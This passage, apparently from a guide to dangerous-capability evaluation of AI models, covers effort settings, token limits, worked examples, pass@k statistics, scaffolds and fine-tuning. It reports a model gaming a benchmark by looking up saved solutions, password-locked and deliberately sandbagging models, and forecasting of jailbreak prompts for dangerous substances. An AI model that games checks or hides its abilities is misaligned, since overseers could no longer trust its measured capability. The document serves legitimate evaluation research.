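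Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared which tasks eight models solved at different levels of reasoning effort, using two sets of exam questions and two sets of agent tasks. At higher effort, models often solved more tasks in total but failed some they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra high on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new ones and lost eight. Each agent task ran only once per setting, and a follow-up with four runs found such losses at rates comparable to chance. The losses are therefore weak evidence that extra reasoning harms a model, but they show that one run at the top setting can miss tasks the model can do.

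Sun and colleagues also tried starting at the lowest effort setting and moving up one level after each failed check. This matched or beat always using the highest setting for every model and benchmark. Part of the advantage presumably comes from having several tries, but the method suits capability tests well because the testers already have a way to check whether the model succeeded.

Higher effort can also produce false successes. In one of the software benchmarks, the project's saved history contained the correct solution. GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

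### Token limits

A token limit can cancel the benefit of a high effort setting, because a reasoning model writes its answer last and may run out of tokens first. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models, warns that people often copy the limit from a setup for models that answer immediately, where it was high enough.

A model's score can change sharply with its token limit. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model limited to 256 tokens scored 51.55% on a test, and 59.2% of its outputs hit the limit. Doubling the limit to 512 cut that share to 3.0% and raised the score to 92.04%. Harder problems need far more tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model's average accuracy fell from 62.4% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens to 31.9% with a limit of 2,048. Even 8,000 would have been too few for the reasoning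 model DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond, where it averaged about 8,100 reasoning tokens on the easy questions and 17,900 on the hard ones, according to *Don't Overthink it* (2025).

A model whose reasoning is cut short can do worse than the same model answering without explicit reasoning. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) limited four models to a fraction of the tokens they normally used on mathematics problems. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17%, against 53% when it answered without explicit reasoning. Su and colleagues suggest that unfinished reasoning misleads the model, though some of these outputs may simply have stopped before giving an answer. Grok 4.1 still scored 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens.

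Cutting off the reasoning does less damage if the tester then asks for an answer. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes an experiment that kept only the first quarter of each chain of reasoning and added a sentence telling the model to conclude. Nearly half of the previously correct solutions stayed correct. This is a reasonable way to save money, and could get an answer from a run that has reached an unavoidable limit, but more than half of the correct answers is a lot to lose in a test of maximum ability.

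Testers can detect the problem by counting how many runs hit the limit. Suppose a model succeeds in 14% of runs and the limit stops another 10% before they finish. With a high enough limit, the success rate could be anywhere from 14% to 24%, so testers can't say that the model is below a 20% threshold. Excluding the unfinished runs would bias the sample toward easy questions, because models tend to reason for longer on harder ones. Testers should instead raise the limit and rerun the tasks that were cut off.

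### Worked examples for reasoning models

DeepSeek tested its R1 model without examples because it suspected that the usual ones would lower the scores. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *From Harm to Help*, using five models of up to 32 billion parameters. To each question, they added up to three of the most similar solved problems from a large collection, with full reasoning written by R1. The examples lowered every model's accuracy. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, one example lowered it by roughly 6–16% and three by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, three examples lowered it by 4–8%.

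Wang and colleagues found two causes. Sometimes a model treated the new question as if it were the example and copied steps that didn't apply. At other times it failed to use the part of the example's method that would have helped. In one case, the example listed forbidden pairs of neighbouring items, and the model kept forbidding pairs even though the new question was about groups of three neighbouring chairs. Choosing the most similar problems as examples probably made copying more likely, so examples picked in another way might do less harm.

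Nori and colleagues found that giving the larger o1-preview five examples also lowered its accuracy on MedQA, and that examples lowered its average accuracy across their medical benchmarks. *Absurd World* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 fell from a perfect score on simple reasoning puzzles to between 88% and 98% with examples in the prompt. Most of the non-reasoning models in that test also got worse, so the problem isn't limited to reasoning models.

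There is also good evidence that examples help. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 30 examples raised the model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five sentiment levels from 76.77% to 91.29%. The examples showed the model where one level ends and the next begins, which it could not have worked out by reasoning. Examples can also make up for missing reasoning. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1-Terra, with reasoning switched off and answers limited to 16 tokens, exceeded 80% on a pattern-completion task once it had 32 examples.

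The form of the examples matters too. Wang and colleagues had models compare an example with the new question, write down which parts of the method should carry over, and then solve the question without seeing the example's solution. Examples used this way raised scores instead of lowering them. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 12 points higher on AIME than it did with no examples. So even if a tester finds that raw examples don't help, the information in them may still be useful.

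### Which form to use

The best starting point depends mainly on how the developer trained the model:

| Kind of model | Worked examples | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, not yet trained to follow instructions | Several, each with written reasoning | Shown in the examples |
| Instruction-following model without built-in reasoning | Compare none with several that include reasoning | Ask for it, and leave room for it |
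| Reasoning model | Start with none; add some if the format or standard is unclear | No special prompt; high effort and a generous token limit |

Examples that give only the answers are a poor choice for multi-step tasks with any of these models. They suit tasks such as classification, where the answer is short and the difficulty is knowing what the tester wants. If a reasoning model only needs to know the format, describing it precisely may be enough and avoids the risk that the model copies the examples.

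OpenAI's policy is to test with the highest-capability settings, which are not always the maximum-effort ones. Testers can compare the top two or three effort settings on practice tasks, use the best one for the real test, and repeat failed tasks with the others. They should also use the practice tasks to compare prompts with and without examples. If they tried ten prompts on the final test and reported only the best, some of its lead would be luck. If ten equally good prompts each had a true success rate of 20% and were run twenty times, the best would typically score around 35%.

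## Best-of-N sampling and repeated attempts

Better prompts help a model do more with one attempt. Testers can also give the model several attempts at the same prompt, which will differ because sampling is random. Best-of-N sampling keeps the best of these attempts. It can turn a model that usually fails into one that nearly always succeeds, provided that a person or an automated check can recognise a successful attempt.

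### Who picks the best attempt

Three ways of combining attempts sound alike but measure different things:

- Best-of-N sampling: a checker, a scoring model or a person picks one of the N attempts, and the result depends on how good that choice is.
- pass@k: this is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The tester's own scoring program finds the success, so the model gets credit even if a user could not have told which attempt was right.
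- Majority voting, or self-consistency: software counts the final answers and returns the most common one, without judging any of them.

With a perfect checker, best-of-N sampling succeeds whenever at least one attempt does, so its success rate equals pass@k for the same number of attempts. With a worse checker it falls short, sometimes far short. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) measured this on 164 short programming problems using Codex-S, an early OpenAI model for writing code. A program counted as correct if it passed unit tests, which run the program and check its outputs. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, picking the one whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average raised this to only 44.5%, while using the unit tests to pick raised it to 77.5%.

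Majority voting over repeated samples needs no checker. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had PaLM write 40 chains of reasoning for each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and took the most common final answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% with a single chain to 74.4%. Their explanation is that correct chains, even when they take different steps, tend to agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones.

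The right answer wins the vote if it is more common than any other answer, even without a majority. But if a wrong answer is more common, extra attempts make the vote less accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. A vote over a hundred attempts would be right less than 5% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most hard science problems. Neither agreement among a few attempts nor the model's uncertainty about its tokens predicted which problems these were.

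Voting also works only when software can determine whether two answers are the same, which is easy for a number or a letter but not for a plan or a program. Testers can therefore use voting for exam questions about biology or chemistry, while best-of-N sampling suits tasks with a built-in check, such as finding the string hidden on the practice server.

### The chance of at least one success

Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds. An attempt then fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all $k$ of them fail is $(1-p)$ multiplied by itself $k$ times, and at least one succeeds in every other case:

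$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

The invented gang broke into the practice server in 14% of its attempts, so it would have a 78% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts. The customer version of the model, which usually refuses, succeeds in only 3% of runs but would still have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The gang's 14% is below the 20% threshold the developer had set in that case, but a second attempt would raise its chance of success to 26%. The threshold therefore means little unless the developer also says how many attempts it allows.

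If a model solves a task with a small probability $p$ on each attempt, it needs about $3/p$ attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. That is about 300 attempts at a task it solves 1% of the time, and 3,000 at one it solves 0.1% of the time.

The formula applies only to attempts that start from the same conditions and draw fresh random tokens. At a temperature of zero, a model often gives much the same answer ten times, so the extra attempts add little. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. More randomness makes each attempt a little worse but the set more varied, and variety raises pass@k because only one attempt has to work. A tester who tunes the temperature for single attempts and keeps it for pass@k will understate the result.

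Attempts also stop being independent if later ones use information from earlier ones, which usually helps an attacker. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a model rewrote its own prompt after each failed hacking exercise. This took one extra model call each time and solved more exercises than the same number of attempts with an unchanged prompt. So pass@k can understate what an attacker would get from k attempts. Pass@k also isn't an upper limit on what further training could achieve, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out.

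### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

Testers don't know $p$. They make $n$ runs and count $c$ successes. It is tempting to put the observed rate, $c/n$, into the formula, but this gives answers that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues used a different estimate, which has since become standard:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the testers' $n$ runs, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs that all failed. The estimate is therefore the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain at least one success. Each group is a fair sample of $k$ independent attempts, so the estimate is right on average.

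Suppose one run in 20 succeeds. Chen and colleagues' method estimates pass@10 at 50%, because a random ten of the 20 runs include that success half the time. Putting the observed 5% rate into the formula gives 40%. If the true rate is also 5%, then 40% is the correct value, so the formula is right in this case. But the number of successes varies between sets of 20 runs. Over many repetitions, the formula averages 34%, while Chen and colleagues' method averages the correct 40%.

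An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single evaluation. If the true success rate is 5%, all of 20 runs will fail about 36% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. The problem is worst when $k$ is close to the number of runs, $n$, as *Don’t Pass@𝑘* warns. A tester who makes ten runs of one task and reports pass@10 can only get 0% or 100%.

The number of attempts can change the result of an evaluation. In an April 2026 test described in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three out of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. From these runs, the estimated chance of at least one success is 53% in two attempts and 92% in five. A tester who ran the model only once would have had about a 70% chance of recording a failure. Some testers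 still run a model only once to save money. *RangeFactory* (2026), a benchmark of simulated networks, gives each model one run per condition and acknowledges that one run cannot show how much results vary within a task.

### Why averages mislead

Most evaluations contain several tasks, and testers have to work out pass@k for each one before averaging. Consider three tasks on which a model succeeds 50%, 5% and 0.1% of the time:

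| Task | One attempt | Ten attempts | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Medium | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Mean | 18% | 47% | 70% |

Applying the formula to the mean rate of 18% would give 87% for ten attempts instead of 47%. That calculation treats every task as equally hard, but most of the extra attempts at the easy task add nothing because the model has already solved it. Readers therefore need the results for each task, not just a published single-attempt average, to calculate pass@10.

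The ranking of two models can also change with the number of attempts. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others, while a second has a 20% chance on every task. With one attempt, the first scores 50% and the second 20%. With ten attempts, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 89%. Training can produce this pattern. Wei and colleagues trained a model on its own successful hacking runs, and after ten passes through the data it did better on the practice exercises with one attempt but worse with many, because its attempts had become more alike. In a dangerous-capability test, the version that scores best with one attempt may therefore not be the most dangerous. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting results for a range from one attempt to 256.

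### What zero successes leave open

Now suppose that all 20 runs fail. The estimated success rate is zero for any number of attempts up to 20, but the true rate may be higher. The calculation used earlier for ten failures shows that 20 failures rule out only rates above about 14% per attempt, at 95% confidence. The invented gang's success rate is also 14%, so 20 failures are compatible with a gang that has a 78% chance of getting in at least once in ten tries.

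The same calculation gives the number of failures that testers need. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with $k$ attempts would succeed less than 20% of the time, they need

$$n = k\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.8} \approx 13.4\,k$$

runs, all of them failures. That means 135 runs to cover an attacker who tries ten times, and 1,343 to cover one who tries a hundred times. At $300 for each run, the smaller of these tests would cost about $40,000 for a single task.

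Testers can learn more from each failure if they record how far the model got. In the AI Security Institute's test, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the simulated attack, but it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. A model that always stopped at the second step would also never have finished, but it would have been much further from succeeding. Partial progress can't be converted directly into a probability of success, though, because a model may get stuck at the same difficult step every time.

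### Thousands of attempts

The largest gains appear when models get far more than ten or twenty attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested models on five problem sets: two of math word problems, one of formal proofs, one of competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real bugs in software projects. On the first four, they drew 10,000 attempts per problem from two Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt involves many steps, they drew 250 per problem from a DeepSeek model with software for navigating and editing code.

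DeepSeek's model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, beating the best system at the time, which fixed 43% with one attempt. Repeated attempts with a weaker model could also be cheaper than one attempt with a stronger model. Five attempts at each fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for about $11 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39.

Some models that almost always failed with one attempt did much better with many. Gemma-2B went from solving 0.02% of the programming problems with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems. However, none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected that those models had seen too little code in training.

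Without a reliable checker, most of these gains disappeared. On the harder mathematics problems, the smaller Llama model found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts and for 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to select the right answer using majority voting, a reward model (a second model trained to score answers) and a combination of the two. Over the same range of attempts, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. For many problems, correct answers were too rare among the attempts for a vote to find them.

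### Forecasting from small samples

Few testers can afford thousands of attempts at every task, so researchers have tried to predict the results from fewer. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved, $C$, often followed a smooth curve,

$$C \approx e^{ak^b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the data. If the curve holds, testers can measure its early part and extend it. It didn't always hold, and one model's results on formal proofs departed from it clearly.

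Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticised the common practice of fitting a straight line to such results on a logarithmic scale. The points on the line come from the same runs, so they aren't independent, and the trend over the first few attempts may differ from the later trend. They instead estimated how success rates vary between tasks by fitting a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) to the number of successes on each task. They also used more of their runs on the tasks that were hardest for the model, because those tasks determine how the success rate changes over many attempts. When checked against 10,000 real attempts per problem, their forecasts were at least as accurate as earlier ones in every case they tried. The method assumes that every task has some chance of success,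 however small, and that no attempt uses information from another.

No method can recover information that the runs don't contain. Suppose a model can never complete one task and completes another 0.1% of the time. In 16 runs of each, there is a 98% chance that it fails every time on both. With 1,000 runs of each, it has a 63% chance of completing the second task at least once. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved a stronger result. If an evaluation takes a random sample of tasks and runs each one $n$ times, the pattern of successes generally doesn't determine pass@k for any $k$ larger than $n$, even with an unlimited number of tasks. Extending the estimates to more attempts therefore requires more runs per task, since adding tasks only makes the existing estimates more precise.

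Singh and Singh then used Brown and colleagues' published data to see how much this matters. For four combinations of model and problem set, they calculated the range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts that would fit the results of 16 runs per task. Depending on the combination, the highest rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. A large ratio doesn't always matter for safety, since failure rates of 0.001% and 2.6% both mean that the model almost always succeeds. On three of the combinations, a forecast of the kind that Kazdan and colleagues recommend moderately overstated the remaining failures. On the fourth, it understated them by a factor of at least 85, because nearly all of them came from a single very hard problem. Understating failures overstates the model's ability, which is the safer mistake in a dangerous-capability test, but nobody can tell from 16 runs which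 way a forecast will be wrong.

#### One dangerous answer among many prompts

A related problem arises when attackers try many different prompts rather than repeating one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied how to predict from a few hundred prompts how effective the best of 90,000 would be. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a version of Claude trained not to refuse. They then tested the prompts on Claude models, including some trained to refuse, and calculated each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model responds with the harmful output.

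They could do this for very rare outputs without millions of runs because they chose one specific harmful sentence per substance and multiplied the probabilities that the model gave to the sentence's tokens. This isn't possible for a hacking task, where a model can succeed through countless sequences of commands.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability among $m$ prompts, $q_m$, roughly followed

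$$-\ln q_m \approx A\,m^{-\beta},$$

with $A$ and $\beta$ fitted to the ten most effective prompts in the small sample. Suppose that the best of 100 prompts works 0.01% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 0.1% of the time. The left-hand side falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, the best of 10,000 prompts will work about 0.6% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 2%.

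When the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic test with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched the answers for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the best prompt would work more than half the time.

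A factor of ten is a wide margin for a developer deciding whether a model is above or below a threshold. The forecasts also assume that attackers draw their prompts from the same source as the testers and don't adapt when prompts fail, but real attackers would adapt. Many of the failures occurred because the models were trained to refuse, so the results are better evidence of how well safeguards withstand large numbers of attempts than of what the models know.

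### When pass@k overstates ability

A random guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, but at least one of ten random guesses is right 94% of the time ($1-0.75^{10}$). On a yes-or-no question, this rises to 99.9%. A high pass@10 on a multiple-choice biology exam is therefore almost no evidence of what a model knows. Testers should score such exams with single attempts or a majority vote. The hidden string on the practice server doesn't have this problem, because nobody could guess a long random string even in ten million attempts.

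Open-ended questions are in between. To check whether the models' rare successes were lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that led to correct answers on GSM8K. More than 90% were sound. For problems that the model solved in 10% of attempts or fewer, 11 of the 15 chains they read were sound, one was faulty, and three belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. In 10,000 attempts, the smaller Llama model occasionally produced that wrong answer and got credit for it. That problem was the only one in the set for which the larger model never got credit.

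Faulty checkers do more damage as successes get rarer. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, and the checker accepts every success but also 1% of the failures. About half of the accepted attempts will then be failures, however many attempts the tester makes. If testers record only whether anything passed, more attempts will eventually produce a "success" on a task the model can't do. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution, so a bad solution could pass on a lucky run. Tests can also reject correct solutions. For 35 of 122 problems in the programming set, they rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct.

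Testers can deal with most of this by reading the successful attempts and running them again. That takes far less work than checking every attempt, since a hard task has few successes. Repeating the original 10,000 attempts is harder, but a program that really exploits a flaw should do so a second time.

### Choosing N from the threat model

The number of attempts in a test should match the number the attacker could make and check. Cybersecurity is one of the fields best suited to repeated attempts, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in worked. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from those that change after each attempt. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can restart it thousands of times, so pass@k with a large $k$ describes this case well. A company's login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords,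 so Wei and colleagues use a single attempt for such targets.

Many real targets allow several attempts but make each one risky. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that the company notices a failed attempt with probability $d$ and shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying gets in with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

If each attempt has a 14% chance of success, the gang's chance of succeeding before the company notices a failure is 62% if the company notices one failure in ten, 25% if it notices half and 14% if it notices all. The AI Security Institute's simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the 92% estimate for five attempts applies only to companies that aren't watching for attacks.

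The gang also doesn't need to rob a particular company. If it tries 20 similar companies once each, it will break into at least one 95% of the time, even if every company notices every failure. Assuming a single attempt is therefore right for a spy who wants one particular firm's secrets, but not for a gang that will take money from anyone. Attackers can sometimes avoid the limit on attempts by building a copy of the target's systems and practising on it first.

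Repetition helps much less when each check is slow or expensive. A model can write a hundred versions of a laboratory procedure in an afternoon, but a would-be poisoner without expert knowledge can only find out which ones work by trying them. Each trial takes time and materials, and might attract attention or injure the person doing it. If this person could manage three trials, testers should evaluate the three procedures they would choose, not the three an expert would pick from the hundred. An attacker with expert help is a different case, because the expert can check the procedures.

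Published tests have used fairly few attempts. Wei and colleagues list 12 in OpenAI's cyber tests of o3 and o4-mini, 30 in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10 in a joint British and American government test of o1. They recommend adding attempts until scores stop rising, and providing evidence that they have. This is a sensible minimum for targets that an attacker can reset, but scores can level off even when many more attempts would solve further tasks. If a model solves a task on 0.1% of attempts, going from 10 attempts to 30 raises its chance of success from 1% to 3%, which barely changes the score, yet an attacker who tries 1,000 times will probably succeed.

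Testers choose their number of runs separately from the number of attempts they assume an attacker will make. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to balance statistical power against cost when choosing the number of runs (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). More runs make the estimate more precise, but the threat model determines which quantity to estimate. A tester concerned with an attacker who tries ten times might make 50 runs and report pass@10, which is much less noisy than making ten runs and reporting whether any succeeded.

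Money is the main limit on how many attempts the invented gang can make. At $300 per attempt and a 14% success rate, a break-in costs it about $2,100 on average, far less than a typical company might pay to get its data back. The gang could afford dozens of attempts, so a test with ten or fewer would be too small. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can reduce the number of attempts by watching for repeated attacks and closing the accounts behind them. But if it publishes the weights, only the attacker's computing costs and the target's defences limit that number.

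## Tools, fine-tuning and larger compute budgets

Anyone who can send text to a model can use few-shot examples, chain-of-thought prompts and repeated attempts. To go further, testers build software around the model, fine-tune it, or pay for much longer runs. These methods take engineering work, money or the ability to train the model, so not every attacker can use all of them.

There is no agreed definition of basic elicitation. METR's minimum already includes a command line and a way to handle long tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models a general-purpose scaffold and budgets of millions of tokens, and still described their methods as deliberately simple. A sensible definition could cover any method that works unchanged on almost any task. This would include a general scaffold, training in following instructions,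 and a higher token limit, so testers have little excuse for omitting them. Building tools for one kind of target, or training the model in one dangerous skill, goes beyond the basics.

### How a scaffold works

A language model only writes text, so other software has to run its commands and keep track of its work. The scaffold that McFadyen and colleagues used is of a common type, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. On the practice server from the invented case, it would work like this:

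1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the goal and a description of the tools, here a command line and the Python programming language.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as one that lists the services running on the server.
3. The scaffold runs the command in a sealed-off test environment and adds the output to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes its next command. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times.
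5. When the text passes 130,000 tokens, the model summarises the earlier steps and the scaffold replaces them with the summary. This is called compaction, and it lets a run continue past the limit of the context window.
6. When the model submits an answer, a program checks it. If the answer is wrong, the scaffold invites the model to refine it or try something substantially different.
7. The run ends when the model succeeds, uses up its token budget, or keeps submitting essentially the same answer.

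A weakness at any step can make a capable model fail. For example, if the summary leaves out a password the model found 200 commands earlier, the model has to find it again.

Letting models resubmit answers raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, by 25.2 percentage points when the scaffold's feedback showed whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 when it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Even the smaller figure is a generous estimate, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct submission, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. As with best-of-N sampling, an attacker gets the full benefit only if they can check the answers.

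More elaborate scaffolds also organise the model's search for a solution. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed several early ones. Reflexion had the model write down what went wrong in one attempt and read these notes before the next. LATS treated possible actions as a branching tree, estimated how promising each branch was, and explored the best ones further. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed the stronger GPT-4 with a basic few-shot prompt, though LATS used about 80 times as much compute per problem.

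### Fine-tuning

A scaffold is of little use if the model ignores instructions or writes commands in the wrong format. Testers can correct such habits with fine-tuning, in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt $x$ and a good response made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and adjust the model's weights to reduce

$$L = -\sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

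This quantity falls as the model assigns more probability to each token in the demonstration. For tool use, a demonstration might show someone choosing a command, reading an error message and correcting the command.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model makes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If no attempt succeeds and the checker gives no partial credit, the model has nothing to learn from.

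Teaching a model to use a tool can take very little training. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions with a web browser, learned from about 6,200 human demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this training used about 0.01% of the computing used to train GPT-3. An attacker who has a model's weights could therefore afford this kind of training even if they could not afford to build the model.

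### Testing elicitation against a known answer

Testers usually can't tell whether fine-tuning has brought out everything a model can do, because they don't know what it can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover. They then fine-tuned the models without the password and measured how much of that ability returned.

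The experiments depend on a distinction between having an ability and showing it. A model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where "reasonable" means that the prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't.

Greenblatt and colleagues used passwords to hide models' abilities in programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. In the programming test, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own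 password.

Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, worked less well. The locked models ended up better than Llama but often far below their own hidden ability, however many demonstrations they got. This is a problem for testing dangerous skills, because a model may become better at a task than anyone available to demonstrate it. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

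Demonstrations from a subject in which nothing had been hidden also did little to bring out abilities hidden in other subjects. Training a model to use tools on harmless tasks might therefore fail to bring out an ability hidden only in, say, biology.

Reinforcement learning gave mixed results. In one version, the model made 640 attempts, trained on the best 64, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors, but only if the locked model's visible performance was already good enough. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it found few correct solutions to learn from.

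An ability that researchers have hidden with a password may be easier to recover than one hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with very small models on a toy task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the amount was still small. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't compare fine-tuning with prompting, because they had made no special effort to build locks that would resist clever prompts.

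*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) tested few-shot prompting, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning on password-locked models. According to a summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), the methods that involved fine-tuning were generally the most effective. A tester who can only send prompts is therefore more likely to miss a hidden ability than one who can train the model.

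A model might also withhold an ability on purpose, even while testers are training it, and better prompts or more attempts don't reliably reveal it. Jang and colleagues built models to do this and found that the ability stayed hidden through reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning on good examples brought it back.

### What an enhancement is worth in training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for comparing post-training enhancements, the compute-equivalent gain. They defined it in four steps:

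1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computing $C$.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the amount of computing, $C'$, that it would take to train a model that performs as well without the enhancement.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and one other tool. Its training took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had no such tools and took about 20 times as many operations to train (about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$). The tools therefore improved performance on those tests by at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning the model to use them took about 0.1% of the compute used in its original training.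 Even with the translator, the tools gave almost no benefit on translation.

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they examined improved performance on at least one benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They put the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, at about a ninefold increase in training compute, because a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters improved more with the prompting than it did when scaled up to 540 billion. On the tasks it suited, a single new method could therefore improve performance more than the fourfold increase in effective compute that triggered a full reassessment under Anthropic's 2024 policy.

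These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. The models they considered reasoned only when asked to, and they already found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting in the newest of these. The measure also doesn't work when a model can't attempt a task at all without the enhancement. No amount of training lets a model operate laboratory equipment it isn't connected to, for example. The measure therefore can't quantify the value of the tools that matter most for some dangerous tasks.

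Users can also trade training compute against compute per task. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that using a tenth of the training compute requires roughly 25 times as much compute per task to get the same performance. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore make up some of the difference by running it for longer, although models with more training still score higher at any given budget.

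### Larger token budgets

Long runs use far more tokens than the model writes. A simple scaffold sends the whole text back to the model at every step, and if the budget counts everything the model reads, each step costs more than the last. If every step adds $c$ tokens to the text, a run of $n$ steps uses

$$c + 2c + \dots + nc = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

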